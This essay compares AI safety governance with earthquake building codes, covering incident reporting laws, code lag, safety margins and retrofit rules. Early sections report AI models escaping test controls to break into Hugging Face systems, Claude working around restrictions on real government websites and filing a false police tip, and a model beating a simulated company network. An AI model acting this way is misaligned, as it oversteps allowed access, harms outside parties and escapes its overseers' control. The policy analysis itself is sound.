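OpenAI led the investigation into its own failure. CrowdStrike, a security company, advised it and helped check its findings. OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). When that article appeared on 24 July, OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. The report came out about a month later.

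METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy models, carried out a separate investigation and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI calls their investigation independent.

That independence had limits. The two groups examined why the models had behaved as they did, while OpenAI and its adviser covered the security failure and the response. OpenAI also owned the models, records and computers, so any outside investigator needed its cooperation. The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission had stronger standing because it was a government inquiry with public hearings, and it could compare failed buildings with sound ones.

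It is also unclear how many specialists remain inside OpenAI to question the company's judgement. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Anthropic's changes

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, Axios reports. In October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

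Anthropic called the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is blunter than the response of OpenAI, which kept some tests running under new controls, but it is easier to enforce because a test either has live access or doesn't. A model may behave differently on a copy of the web, though, so Anthropic could lose information about how Claude acts on the real one. A temporary ban makes sense while engineers work out safer arrangements, but the company will eventually need to say what would justify lifting it.

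Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has changed for other reasons. Its third version took effect in February 2026, months before these disclosures. The company dropped its unconditional promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards, and promised regular public reports on risk instead. It argued that stopping would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on.

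That argument has some force, since a pause by one developer does not remove the hazard from other developers' models. But the revision relaxed a commitment that no incident had shown to be too strict. Japan's 1959 amendment is a warning, since buildings designed under its looser stress limits collapsed unusually often in the Kobe earthquake. A developer that relaxes a rule needs evidence about the hazard as well as about its competitors.

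### What developers must report by law

California's SB 53, which is in force, requires developers of "frontier" models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

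| Rules | What developers report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; the AI Act's own reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
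| RAISE Act | Safety incidents, to New York State | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

How a law defines an incident matters more than its deadlines. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, caused either by someone tampering with or stealing a model's parameters or by the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

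The Hugging Face break-in could count only under the last definition, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The models got round OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could argue that they did so by hacking rather than deception, or that a test of hacking ability was designed to bring out such behaviour. The other side could reply that OpenAI had asked the models to attack the test's targets but never to escape. Whether an incident counts should not depend on such a fine argument when its own developer called it a "warning shot".

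The EU code has a more suitable category, because companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is injured. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, and the model behind most of the break-in was for internal use only. Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part, so the company would have struggled to argue that the incident fell entirely outside the rules.

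SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions that determine who must report: those of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. This requirement does not extend to the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what developers must report. Lawmakers can still amend that definition, but the law does not require anyone to check whether it has missed important cases.

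A reporting system also depends on developers noticing their own incidents. In July, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026). A 15-day deadline that starts on discovery doesn't make developers discover incidents sooner, so compulsory monitoring would help more.

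SB 53 also gives companies' own frameworks some legal force. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must follow the framework they publish and review it every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with this law and the EU code in mind, and included sections on reporting incidents and on changing the document. OpenAI (2026) says this document is still based on its Preparedness Framework.

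One side effect is that a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. A court could easily establish that a developer broke its framework if the framework says "we will pause within 30 minutes," but probably not if it promises "appropriate action."

Proposals made in California in November 2026, which are not law, would go further than reporting by adding baseline safety standards and an authority to shut systems down. A baseline would reduce the advantage of vague promises, because developers could no longer choose their own minimum. A shutdown power would fill a gap like the one in Los Angeles in 1994, when building officials needed emergency powers from the city council before they could stop builders from using the defective joint. But the power would help only if officials had enough evidence to use it, and companies currently hold most of that evidence.

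### Should companies write their own rules?

Critics object that a developer that writes its own rules can change them whenever they become inconvenient. In its second framework, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called that version better than the first but "totally inadequate", partly because it did not state how confident the company had to be that its safeguards worked, so weak evidence could satisfy it.

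The usual argument for leaving revisions to developers is that only they can move fast enough. OpenAI made monitoring compulsory within four weeks of disclosing the break-in, while Los Angeles took more than six months to suspend use of the welded joint. A regulator would also have needed OpenAI's help to find out which tests lacked monitoring. But in its policy paper, OpenAI asks governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen them as models improve.

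The record supports the reply for emergency measures, but not for formal rules. OpenAI quickly changed what its engineers did, but it has been much slower to commit itself in writing. New Zealand changed the legal hazard factor for Christchurch in 86 days. OpenAI has already spent longer than that on its framework, though that is a much larger task than replacing a few numbers.

Speed also matters more when tightening a rule than when relaxing one. A developer that imposes a monitoring requirement too hastily wastes computing power and delays research, but it can correct that mistake later, whereas resuming dangerous work too early may affect people outside the company. OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days after it and the outside investigators published their reports, which left little time for anyone else to read them and object. A developer could reasonably be allowed to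 impose a pause immediately, as New Zealand's officials were allowed to act first and consult later, but be required to show its evidence to an outside reviewer before lifting the pause.

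## Why does new knowledge take so long to reach the standard?

Code lag is the time between learning that a standard is inadequate and having a better one govern what is built or run. People first have to notice a problem, and researchers have to work out how big it is. A committee then drafts a new rule, and an authority gives it legal force. Even then, buildings or AI models made under the old rule stay in use until new ones replace them.

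New Zealand took 86 days to change the hazard factor for Christchurch. But it began work on new hazard figures for the whole country in 2020, and as of December 2026 designers still don't have to use them.

### The 2022 hazard model

New Zealand's earthquake standard, NZS 1170.5, dates from 2004 and relies on a national hazard model from 2002. GNS Science's 2010 update to the model included little new science and never became part of the Building Code, according to MBIE's *National Seismic Hazard Model* (2022).

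New Zealand's old seismic hazard model allowed only one fault to rupture in each earthquake. Most of the country's historical earthquakes had involved more than one, including the magnitude 7.8 earthquake near Kaikōura in 2016. *Overview of TS 1170.5:2025 and Changes from NZS 1170.5:2004* (Elwood, Gerstenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports that early results and studies of individual sites already pointed to large increases in hazard before the full revision began. The ministry and the state's earthquake insurer commissioned that revision in 2020.

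Working out the size of the problem took about two years. Around 60 scientists and engineers built the new model, and a 17-member panel reviewed their work from the start. A second, international panel examined how the team made its decisions. The new model combined several competing models and showed how much their results differed, whereas earlier versions gave a single estimate for each place.

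The estimated hazard rose almost everywhere. It rose by an average of about 50 per cent or more over the 2010 model, according to a government statement on Scoop, *Technical Specification For The Design Of New Buildings Out For Public Comment*. Property Council New Zealand reports that it almost doubled in Wellington and rose 2.5 times in Dunedin, from a much lower base. In the most active regions, the main cause was better data on how strongly the ground shakes. In quieter regions, it was a new estimate of where and how often earthquakes happen.

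Suppose that at one site, shaking twice as strong is four times as rare, so shaking 1.5 times as strong is 1.5², or 2.25, times as rare. If the new model raises the site's 500-year shaking by 50 per cent, the shaking that an existing building was designed for has a return period of 500/2.25, or about 222 years. The chance that shaking will exceed that level during a 50-year building life rises from about 10 per cent to about 20 per cent.

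In 2022 three engineering societies quickly published guidance on structures that cope well even if the hazard estimate is wrong, as NZGS's *Interim Advice on 2022 National Seismic Hazard Model* (2022) describes. But they warned that the hazard model was not a design document, so someone still had to turn it into rules.

A working group did most of that by mid-2023. It voted on every proposed change, and for each vote against, it had to alter the proposal, persuade the objector or rule the objection unpersuasive. Standards New Zealand released a draft of the new document, TS 1170.5, in February 2024 and at first allowed four weeks for comments. It published the final version 21 months later, in November 2025.

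The committee used some of that time to improve the document. The draft had kept an adjustment from the 2004 standard for sites near major faults. The committee removed it after further study showed that, combined with the new model, it would significantly overestimate the hazard at those sites. If the ministry had made the draft compulsory in 2024, some owners would have paid for strength their buildings did not need.

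### Why the new figures are still optional

TS 1170.5 is a technical specification, which has a lower status than a standard. The Building Code still cites the 2004 standard, so designers can keep using it. A designer who prefers the new figures can use them as an "alternative solution" by showing the council that the particular design meets the Code. The *New Zealand Society for Earthquake Engineering Newsletter* (2025) states that the specification is not a legal requirement.

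Elwood and colleagues say the new rules were issued as a specification because that could reach engineers sooner than a standard. Officials also wanted the rules "road tested" by practising engineers before considering them for the Code. The ministry needs a cost-benefit analysis, which will draw on the engineers' experience, before it can consult on citing the specification.

Another practical worry was that some conventional ways of designing a building are close to their limits under the new forces in the most seismically active areas, according to *Questions and Answers* (2024), a guide by the engineering firm Beca. Beca also argues that the industry needs a stable minimum while engineers find out what the new values would cost.

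These are good reasons for a trial, but a voluntary one is a poor way to measure cost. The developers most likely to volunteer are those who value a stronger building or can get one cheaply. A developer who expects designing for the new forces to add a lot to the price can use the old standard, so the ministry will learn little about the projects that a compulsory rule would affect most. It could also pay engineers to design a random sample of ordinary buildings to both standards and compare the costs.

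The trial has no fixed end. Standards New Zealand should review a technical specification within three years, in this case by November 2028. It can then turn the specification into a standard, revise it, withdraw it or confirm it for another three years. The next Building Code update is also due in 2028. MBIE's *Programme of work* (2026) lists seismic risk among the topics for future updates but gives no date. If the new figures miss the 2028 update, the next update would come in 2031.

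That would fit the current forecast of the early 2030s in a Property Council New Zealand article. An earlier version of the article gave a date of 2027 for the change. Politics may matter as much as engineering. In *Draft Standards New Zealand TS 1170.5 Released*, Engineering New Zealand warned members that the pace might depend on "the Government's priorities and commitments".

New Zealand's Parliament has moved faster where a change saves money. In September 2026 it unanimously passed a law that is expected to take about half of the buildings off the country's earthquake-prone list and save NZ$8.2 billion. According to Xinhua's *New Zealand reforms earthquake-prone building rules* (2026), the law includes new seismic zones based on the latest science, which were to take effect the day after formal approval.

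If the Code adopts the new figures in 2031, nine years will have passed since the model came out. At the hypothetical site above, the chance of shaking beyond the old design level in those nine years is only about 4 per cent. The larger problem is the buildings that go up in the meantime, each of which will face the higher risk for 50 years or more. And if a city replaces 2 per cent of its buildings a year, half of the old ones will still be standing 34 years after the rule changes.

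### The American route

New knowledge about earthquakes passes through more organisations in the United States. USGS produces the national hazard model. A FEMA-funded committee turns that model into recommended rules, the NEHRP Provisions, named after the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program. The American Society of Civil Engineers then decides what to include in ASCE 7, its standard for building loads. The International Building Code refers to ASCE 7, but it is a model code and has legal force only where states and cities adopt it, often with changes.

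| Step | Previous round | Current round |
|---|---|---|
| USGS hazard model | 2018 | 2023, revised in August 2026 |
| NEHRP Provisions | 2020 edition | 2026 edition |
| ASCE 7 | 2022 edition | 2028 edition |
| International Building Code | 2024 edition | 2030 edition |
| Adoption by a state | California's 2025 code, in force since January 2026 | After the 2030 edition appears |

The previous round took about eight years to get from the hazard model to California's builders. The current one will take at least seven to reach the model code, if it keeps to the schedule in EERI's *2026 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions*. The code body finalised the 2027 edition of the International Building Code this year and, according to NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026), expected to publish it in September. That is too early to include the 2028 edition of ASCE 7, so the 2023 hazard model has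 to wait for the next edition of the building code.

The wait matters because the 2023 model is quite different from the last one. USGS says new tools identified nearly 500 more faults that could produce a damaging earthquake. *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model* describes substantial increases and decreases in estimated hazard, so some owners may be paying for more strength than the new estimate supports, while others may have too little.

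American engineers can correct a mistake between editions of a standard. S. K. Ghosh Associates' *Understanding the Multi-Period Soil-Modified Design Response Spectra of ASCE 7-22* describes a change for the central and eastern states that the ASCE committee decided to issue as a supplement to the 2022 standard. If a state adopts the 2024 model code without also adopting this correction, its builders will keep using the uncorrected values.

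Much of the American delay comes from consultation. According to Carter and Yuan's *Mitigate Seismic Risk Through Earthquake Resistant Buildings*, the committee for the 2026 provisions has 28 voting members, and it and its subcommittees include engineers, researchers, building owners, officials and makers of building materials. These people know what builders can do, but some also have products to sell. The American Wood Council, the timber industry's trade body, writes in *Shaping Seismic and Wind Design Criteria* that it played a leading role throughout the update, particularly on a design factor for one kind of timber floor and roof panel.

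The delay has also given scientists time to find errors. More than 50 reviewers advised on the 2023 hazard model, but USGS had to revise it three years later. USGS's *Mean Seismic Hazard Curves and Uniform-Hazard Ground Motion Values* (2026) lists corrections for a few faults in the central and eastern states and changes to how the model treats uncertainty. A faster process would have put the uncorrected version into building codes.

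### Europe's missing AI standards

The European Union set a date for companies to comply with parts of its AI Act before anyone had written the technical standards. The Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and leaves the detail to officially recognised European standards, known as harmonised standards.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the EU AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The first draft standard, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply nine months later, in August 2026.

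CEN and CENELEC responded by allowing some delayed drafts to skip the final formal vote if the earlier public vote went well. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the duties until standards or other guidance existed. The duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and by August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

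The case for postponing the Act's duties until standards are ready resembles the complaint of Los Angeles designers in 1994, who had to pass a test with no agreed pass mark. But if a duty takes effect only once its standard is ready, companies have a reason to let the standard run late, and their experts sit on the committees that write it. The proposal limits that incentive by setting final dates. Even so, people harmed by a high-risk system in the meantime would have less protection than under the Act's original schedule.

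The Act provides a quicker route for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can rely on the EU's code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts wrote the code in about ten months, and it came out in July 2025, two months late but just before the duties began. A developer has a stronger reason to use the code than a New Zealand designer has to use TS 1170.5, because the developer has no older official method to use instead.

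Even ten months is slow compared with recent progress in AI hacking. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, first saw a model beat its small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December it reported that two versions of OpenAI's Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier model, Sol, had never done so. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, a committee that had started work in April using the small network to measure danger would have needed a new measure by December.

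### How much margin would a growing hazard need?

A committee could allow for growth by making its safeguards stronger than today's models require. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every *d* months. The committee measures it today, takes *L* months to write the rule, and then leaves the rule in force for *T* months until the next one replaces it. By the last day, *T* + *L* months have passed since the measurement, so the safeguards need a margin of:

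2^((*T* + *L*)/*d*)

If the ability doubles every six months and drafting takes six months, a rule that lasts a year needs a margin of 2^(18/6), or 8. A rule that lasts three years needs a margin of 2^(42/6), or 128. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates, with the same drafting time. All the figures are illustrative.

| The ability doubles every | Rule lasts 3 months | Rule lasts 1 year | Rule lasts 3 years |
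|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.8 | 23 | 1,450 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 | 128 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.8 | 38 |

Drafting a rule one month faster reduces the margin it needs exactly as much as replacing it one month sooner. If the hazard doubled every six months, it would grow by 50 per cent in about three and a half months. That is the average increase in earthquake hazard that New Zealand found in 2022.

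The best-known measurements of growth use the length of the tasks that models can finish. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then tested models on the same tasks. The length of task that the best models completed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gave a doubling time of roughly eight months. At that rate, the margin for a one-year rule is about 5. Both estimates are from 2025, before the models that beat the institute's networks, so they may understate current growth.

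Task length is also only a rough guide to danger, because a model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as harmful. It may gain almost nothing until it can complete a whole attack, and then become much more dangerous at once, as the difference between Sol and Astra on the hardest network suggests. Defenders also use the same models to find and repair flaws, which could slow the growth in actual harm. Even if the danger could be measured, there is no obvious way to make a safeguard 128 times as strong. Engineers can calculate how much steel a larger force requires, but nobody has a similar formula for how well a test environment must be isolated.

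These problems make the formula unsuitable for setting a limit directly, but it is more useful for choosing how long a rule should last. If the doubling time could be anywhere from four to eight months, the answer ranges from 38 to 1,450 over three years, so the margin would be little more than a guess. Over three months, the answer ranges only from 2.2 to 4.8.

### What would shorten the lag?

The simplest remedy is a fixed review date, but New Zealand's Building Code shows how hard it is to keep reviews frequent. According to NZGS, the ministry (MBIE) introduced updates on two set dates a year after the construction industry complained that changes came without a pattern. In 2020 it switched to one a year because people were struggling to respond to so many proposals, according to the *Biannual Building Code update Programme*. In July 2025 it announced the present interval of three years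 (*Building Code reviews moving to a three-year cycle*, 2025).

Builders had good reasons to want a three-year review cycle. Master Builders' *Real progress, practical steps, and more to come* describes rules that arrived with little notice and that councils interpreted differently. A three-year cycle leaves time for training and needs only one large consultation. It also delays updates, because knowledge that arrives at a random moment waits an average of 18 months for the next review. The ministry can still make urgent safety changes between reviews, but it has not used that power to make the 2022 hazard figures compulsory.

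A review can instead start when a test result crosses a set level. This avoids consultations while little is changing, but nobody can plan for the date, and commenters may get very little notice. The level also has to be well below the safety limit, because the ability being tested can keep growing until a new rule is ready. If developers test every three months, drafting takes six months and the ability doubles every six months, it could grow by a factor of 2^(9/6), or 2.8, over those nine months. In that case, the review would need to start at about 35 per cent of the limit.

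That works only if tests can detect partial progress. If one model never beats a test network and the next beats it every time, testers get no warning, so they also need tasks of intermediate difficulty. A new model might pass both the warning level and the limit in one step, so a trigger also needs a temporary safeguard that is written and consulted on beforehand and applies at once. Whoever runs the test must not benefit from a low score.

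Margins cause the least disruption because the rule does not have to change. TS 1170.5 includes one for places with few recorded earthquakes, where scientists are least sure of the hazard. In the 2004 standard, the minimum design level was based on an unknown fault producing at most a magnitude 6.5 earthquake. The 2022 model allows up to 8.0. Designing everywhere for an earthquake that large 20 kilometres away would have been extreme, so the group set the minimum for the whole country at a high estimate of Auckland's hazard, which it considered 90 per cent likely to be enough.

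In Auckland this is 15 to 50 per cent above the average estimate. Elwood and colleagues calculate that, in a rare earthquake, it could cut the risk to life there by about 60 per cent and the economic loss by about 30 per cent. But every owner in a low-hazard area pays for that protection, including the great majority who will never need it. An AI developer would have to use more computing power and accept slower research. The public should have a say in the size of the margin, but it needs to be consulted only once.

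An interim specification lets people use new knowledge before the formal process ends. TS 1170.5 needed only a short public consultation because it was voluntary, but that also means it protects only the occupants of buildings whose owners choose it. In addition, two official documents now give different answers to the same question. Beca noted in 2024 that it was unclear how the workplace safety regulator would treat an owner who ignored the newer document. AI standard-setters could avoid these problems by making an interim rule compulsory for the few developers with the most capable models and optional for everyone else. A mistake in the rule would then affect only those few companies, which have the staff to comply quickly and report problems.

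Expiry dates stop an interim rule from becoming permanent by neglect. But somebody has to collect evidence and consult again before each deadline, and companies cannot be sure what will apply afterwards. Renewal can also become a formality, which is a risk when a committee may confirm a specification for another three years.

It matters whether requirements or approvals expire. If a monitoring requirement lapses because a committee is late, people lose protection without anyone having decided that they should. If a developer's approval to use a particular isolation method lapses, the developer has to test the method against its newest model before using it again. The delay then falls on the developer, which wants to go ahead and has the best information about whether the method still works.

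## What should happen to systems built under the old rules?

A new building code rarely applies to existing buildings. Officials enforce it mainly when someone applies for permission to build, and the owner of a finished building has no reason to apply. Some cities, including Seattle and Portland, can require an earthquake evaluation when an owner later applies to change a building's use or let more people occupy it, but an owner who changes nothing never triggers one.

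Ordering every owner to meet each new code would be enormously expensive. Strengthening a finished building means opening up its walls and often moving people out. Many owners complied with the rules that applied at the time of construction, and owners also lobby against new requirements. *Analysis of seismic risk mitigation programmes in overseas jurisdictions* (Filippova, Hopkins and Ingham, 2025) describes how Los Angeles spent eight years on cost studies, drafts and hearings before its council in 1981 ordered owners to strengthen unreinforced masonry buildings.

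Governments that want old buildings strengthened therefore tend to write a separate retrofit law for the most dangerous ones. These laws matter more in New Zealand than in the other countries that Filippova and colleagues compared, where courts can hold a negligent owner liable for deaths in a foreseeable collapse. New Zealand has no such civil liability.

### Five retrofit programmes

| Programme | Who must act | Deadline | Who pays | Progress |
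|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's 1995 law | Owners of many large public-use buildings must assess them; most private retrofits are voluntary | National targets, now 2035 for homes | Owners typically pay 55–77% of a retrofit, governments the rest | 90% of homes earthquake-resistant in 2023 |
| Los Angeles, 2015: wooden buildings with soft ground floors | Owners | 7 years after the city's order | Owners, who can pass half the cost to tenants | 76% complete in February 2024 |
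| Los Angeles, 2015: older concrete buildings | Owners | 25 years after the order | Owners | 6% complete in February 2024 |
| California's hospital law, SB 1953 (1994) | Hospitals | To stay standing: 2008, later 2020; to stay in operation: 2030 | Hospitals, with small state grants | 674 buildings short of the 2030 standard in 2024 |
| New Zealand's system, in force since 2017 | Owners of buildings with less than about a third of a new building's earthquake capacity | 7.5 to 35 years, plus 4 years added in 2024 | Owners | Stalled by early 2026 |

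The two Los Angeles programmes are the easiest to compare, because the same city started them at the same time. Strengthening the ground floor of a wooden apartment block costs $80,000 to $160,000, or about $11,000 per home. Owners can recover half the cost from tenants over ten years, up to $38 a month. Retrofitting an average seven-storey concrete building costs $2.1 million to $6.8 million, and banks are reluctant to lend because a stronger building doesn't earn higher rent.

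Enforcement also matters. The concrete ordinance gave owners three years to file a simple checklist but set no explicit penalty for missing the deadline. Six years into the programme, only 31 per cent had met this first requirement. LADBS's *Non-Ductile Concrete Retrofit Program Status as of February 1st, 2024* (2024), a report from the city's building department, puts the figure at 62 per cent. Some owners may be waiting to see whether the city penalises those who ignore the law.

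LADBS's *Soft Story Retrofit Program Status as of February 1, 2024* (2024) counts retrofits as complete for 9,377 of 12,347 wooden buildings, but some of the remaining owners had until November 2024. The city's records were also unreliable. In Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (2024), owners complained that the city had listed their finished retrofits as unfinished, and some had lost prospective tenants as a result.

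There is good evidence that compulsion works. A 1986 California law made cities in the highest-risk zone list their unreinforced masonry buildings, but let each city choose what to do about them. By 2006, owners had strengthened or demolished 87 per cent of the buildings in cities with compulsory programmes, according to Filippova and colleagues, compared with 13 to 25 per cent where the programme was voluntary or only notified owners. Cities that chose compulsory programmes may have had richer or more willing owners, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Voluntary programmes with financial incentives did only slightly better than those without, at 20 per cent compared with 14.

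Disclosure rules can lead owners to fix old buildings before the law requires it. In 2005 Berkeley ordered owners of buildings with soft ground floors to have them evaluated, tell their tenants and post a warning sign. By 2013 owners had retrofitted 40 per cent of the buildings, though the city did not order any strengthening until 2014.

Japan relies mostly on subsidies, publicity and compulsory assessments, and has done best where the government owns the buildings. The share of earthquake-resistant public school buildings rose from 44.5 per cent in 2002 to 99.6 per cent in 2021, according to nippon.com's *Nearly 100% of Japan’s Public Elementary and Junior High School Buildings*.

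Most of the progress on housing came from replacing old homes rather than retrofitting them. Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism reports that the share of earthquake-resistant homes rose from 75 per cent in 2003 to 90 per cent in 2023. Over those 20 years, the number of homes with inadequate resistance fell from about 11.5 million to 5.7 million. But the number of occupied homes from before the 1981 code also fell, from 18.5 million to 11.8 million, as owners demolished them or moved out. If weak and adequate homes had been demolished or vacated at the same rate, about 7.3 million weak ones would have remained without retrofits. This suggests that retrofits strengthened about 1.6 million weak homes, or fewer if owners tended to demolish the weakest first.

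Getting the remaining homes strengthened is difficult. About four in five are detached houses, and progress tends to be slowest in towns with many older residents, who may see little point in an expensive retrofit. The ministry expected to miss its 2030 target for nearly eliminating weak homes, so it moved the date to 2035.

California has repeatedly extended its seismic deadlines for hospitals. *Changes to Seismic Safety Law*, from HCAI, the state department that oversees hospital buildings, lists 17 laws since 2000, several of which granted more time. Hospitals have a serious argument about cost. *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions*, from KFF Health News, cites a 2019 RAND study that estimated the cost of meeting the 2030 requirement at $34 billion to $143 billion. The hospitals' own association paid for the study. Nurses' unions reply that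 hospitals have had 30 years to comply. In 2024 the governor vetoed a five-year extension open to every hospital but signed one of up to three years for small, rural and struggling hospitals, which must submit a plan with milestones.

More recent figures look better. Shinkman (2025), in *Full Hospital Quake Compliance Nears*, reports that nearly 91 per cent of 2,976 hospital buildings comply. This may refer to the older requirement to stay standing. The 674 buildings that fell short of the 2030 standard a year earlier would be about 23 per cent of that total, well above the roughly 9 per cent that Shinkman's figure implies do not comply.

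Other programmes could copy one feature of the hospital law, which lets owners reduce the danger either by strengthening a building or by changing its use. HCAI's *Hospital Seismic Safety* explains that a building that misses the standard must stop providing acute care, but the hospital can still use it for something else.

### A rating that falls while the building stays the same

New Zealand rates an existing building by its assessed earthquake capacity as a percentage of what a new building on the site would need. Engineers call this %NBS, for "new building standard":

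%NBS = 100 × (capacity of the existing building) / (capacity required of a new one)

A building can lose points without any physical change if the requirement for new ones rises. In Christchurch, the hazard factor *Z* went from 0.22 to 0.30 in 2011. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, a building that had exactly met the old requirement now rates:

100 × 0.22 / 0.30 = 73%

The law treats a building as earthquake-prone if it rates below 34 per cent and its failure could hurt people or damage other property. A building that rated 40 per cent under the old *Z* would drop to 29, and its owner would be legally required to strengthen it. Any building that had rated between 34 and about 46 per cent would likewise fall below 34.

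To stop this from happening again, New Zealand froze the hazard level used in these legal assessments at the date its present system began, 1 July 2017. Engineers must compare an old building with what the rules would have required of a new one on that date. The assessments therefore use Christchurch's hazard factor of 0.30, which was already in force, but not the higher estimates in the 2022 hazard model.

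The main reason for the freeze is to give owners certainty. Without it, an owner who had just strengthened a building to 40 per cent could have to strengthen it again if a 50 per cent rise in hazard cut its rating to 27 per cent. Owners who expected this would put off the work. The freeze also keeps engineers working on the worst buildings instead of reassessing buildings that councils had already cleared. It has little effect on which buildings in a city rank as the weakest, because a rise in hazard lowers most ratings there by a similar proportion.

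The drawback is that the rating understates the danger. At the hypothetical site where shaking twice as strong is four times as rare, shaking a third as strong as the 500-year level would occur about every 500/9, or 56, years. If the true 500-year shaking is 50 per cent stronger than the rating assumes, a building rated at 33 per cent would face shaking beyond its rated capacity about every 25 years, but its legal rating would still be 33 per cent.

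The freeze was reasonable for deciding what owners must do, but tenants, banks and insurers also used the number to judge how safe a building was. New Zealand could have kept the legal duty fixed and published a second figure based on current science.

### New Zealand's 2026 reform

Parliament replaced much of this system with a September 2026 law that will take about half of the buildings off the earthquake-prone list and, by the government's estimate, save NZ$8.2 billion. According to the New Zealand Government's *Govt delivers earthquake-prone building reforms* (2026), only unreinforced masonry buildings and certain multi-storey concrete buildings will remain, and only in places with medium or high seismic hazard. Auckland, Northland and the Chatham Islands leave the system entirely, while parts of coastal Otago, including Dunedin, move from low to medium seismic hazard. Most of the other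 changes take effect on 1 July 2027.

The reform also drops %NBS ratings. Under the New Zealand Government's *Building (Earthquake-prone Buildings) Amendment Bill*, as introduced, a building's type, height and location largely determine what its owner must do. Some owners need to do nothing, while others must secure outside walls that could fall on people, fix particular weaknesses, or carry out a full retrofit. Councils can extend deadlines by up to 15 years. A new hazard estimate will no longer lower a building's rating, but it also won't bring a building into the system unless the Act's map of seismic zones is redrawn.

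The argument for a narrower system is that the old one required work many owners couldn't afford, with almost no public subsidies. Scoop's *Submissions Open For The Building (Earthquake-Prone Building Deadlines And Other Matters) Amendment* (2024) describes an earlier bill, passed that year, to extend deadlines by four years. In small towns, a retrofit could cost more than the building was worth, and leaving a building empty to decay doesn't make anyone safer. The Natural Hazards Commission (2026), the state body that insures homes against earthquakes, told Parliament that compliance had stalled and that %NBS was widely misunderstood.

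Engineers mostly agreed with the bill's direction. The *Submission on the Building (Earthquake-prone Buildings) Amendment Bill* (2026) from NZSEE, the country's society for earthquake engineering, argues that simpler rules would let owners spend money on strengthening instead of complex assessments. A team from the society visited Taiwan after the 2024 Hualien earthquake and found that retrofits aimed at a building's worst weakness had significantly reduced the risk to life. Property Council (2026) and Engineering New Zealand's *Submission on the Building (Earthquake-prone Buildings) Amendment Bill* (2026) also supported concentrating on the highest risks.

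Others thought the bill went too far. Te Tira Whakamātaki and a Māori emergency management network opposed it as drafted in their *Submission on the Building (Earthquake-Prone Buildings) Amendment Bill* (2026), arguing that it would expose people to more risk. NZSEE objected that hospitals, schools and emergency centres would no longer be among the buildings that owners must fix first. It wanted extensions limited to five years, with any further time granted only case by case.

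The biggest dispute was over Auckland. Its hazard is low, but a third of New Zealanders live there, and it has about 2.5 times as many earthquake-prone buildings as Wellington. The Natural Hazards Commission cites an estimate that basic strengthening would cut the losses from a large Auckland earthquake from NZ$56 billion to NZ$13.5 billion. The value of that work depends on how likely the earthquake is. If it had a 2 per cent chance of happening in 50 years, strengthening would avoid an expected NZ$0.85 billion of losses over that time, not counting deaths. Full retrofits across the city could easily cost more than that, but tying back parapets above busy streets probably would not. Both NZSEE and the Commission asked for at least the parapet work.

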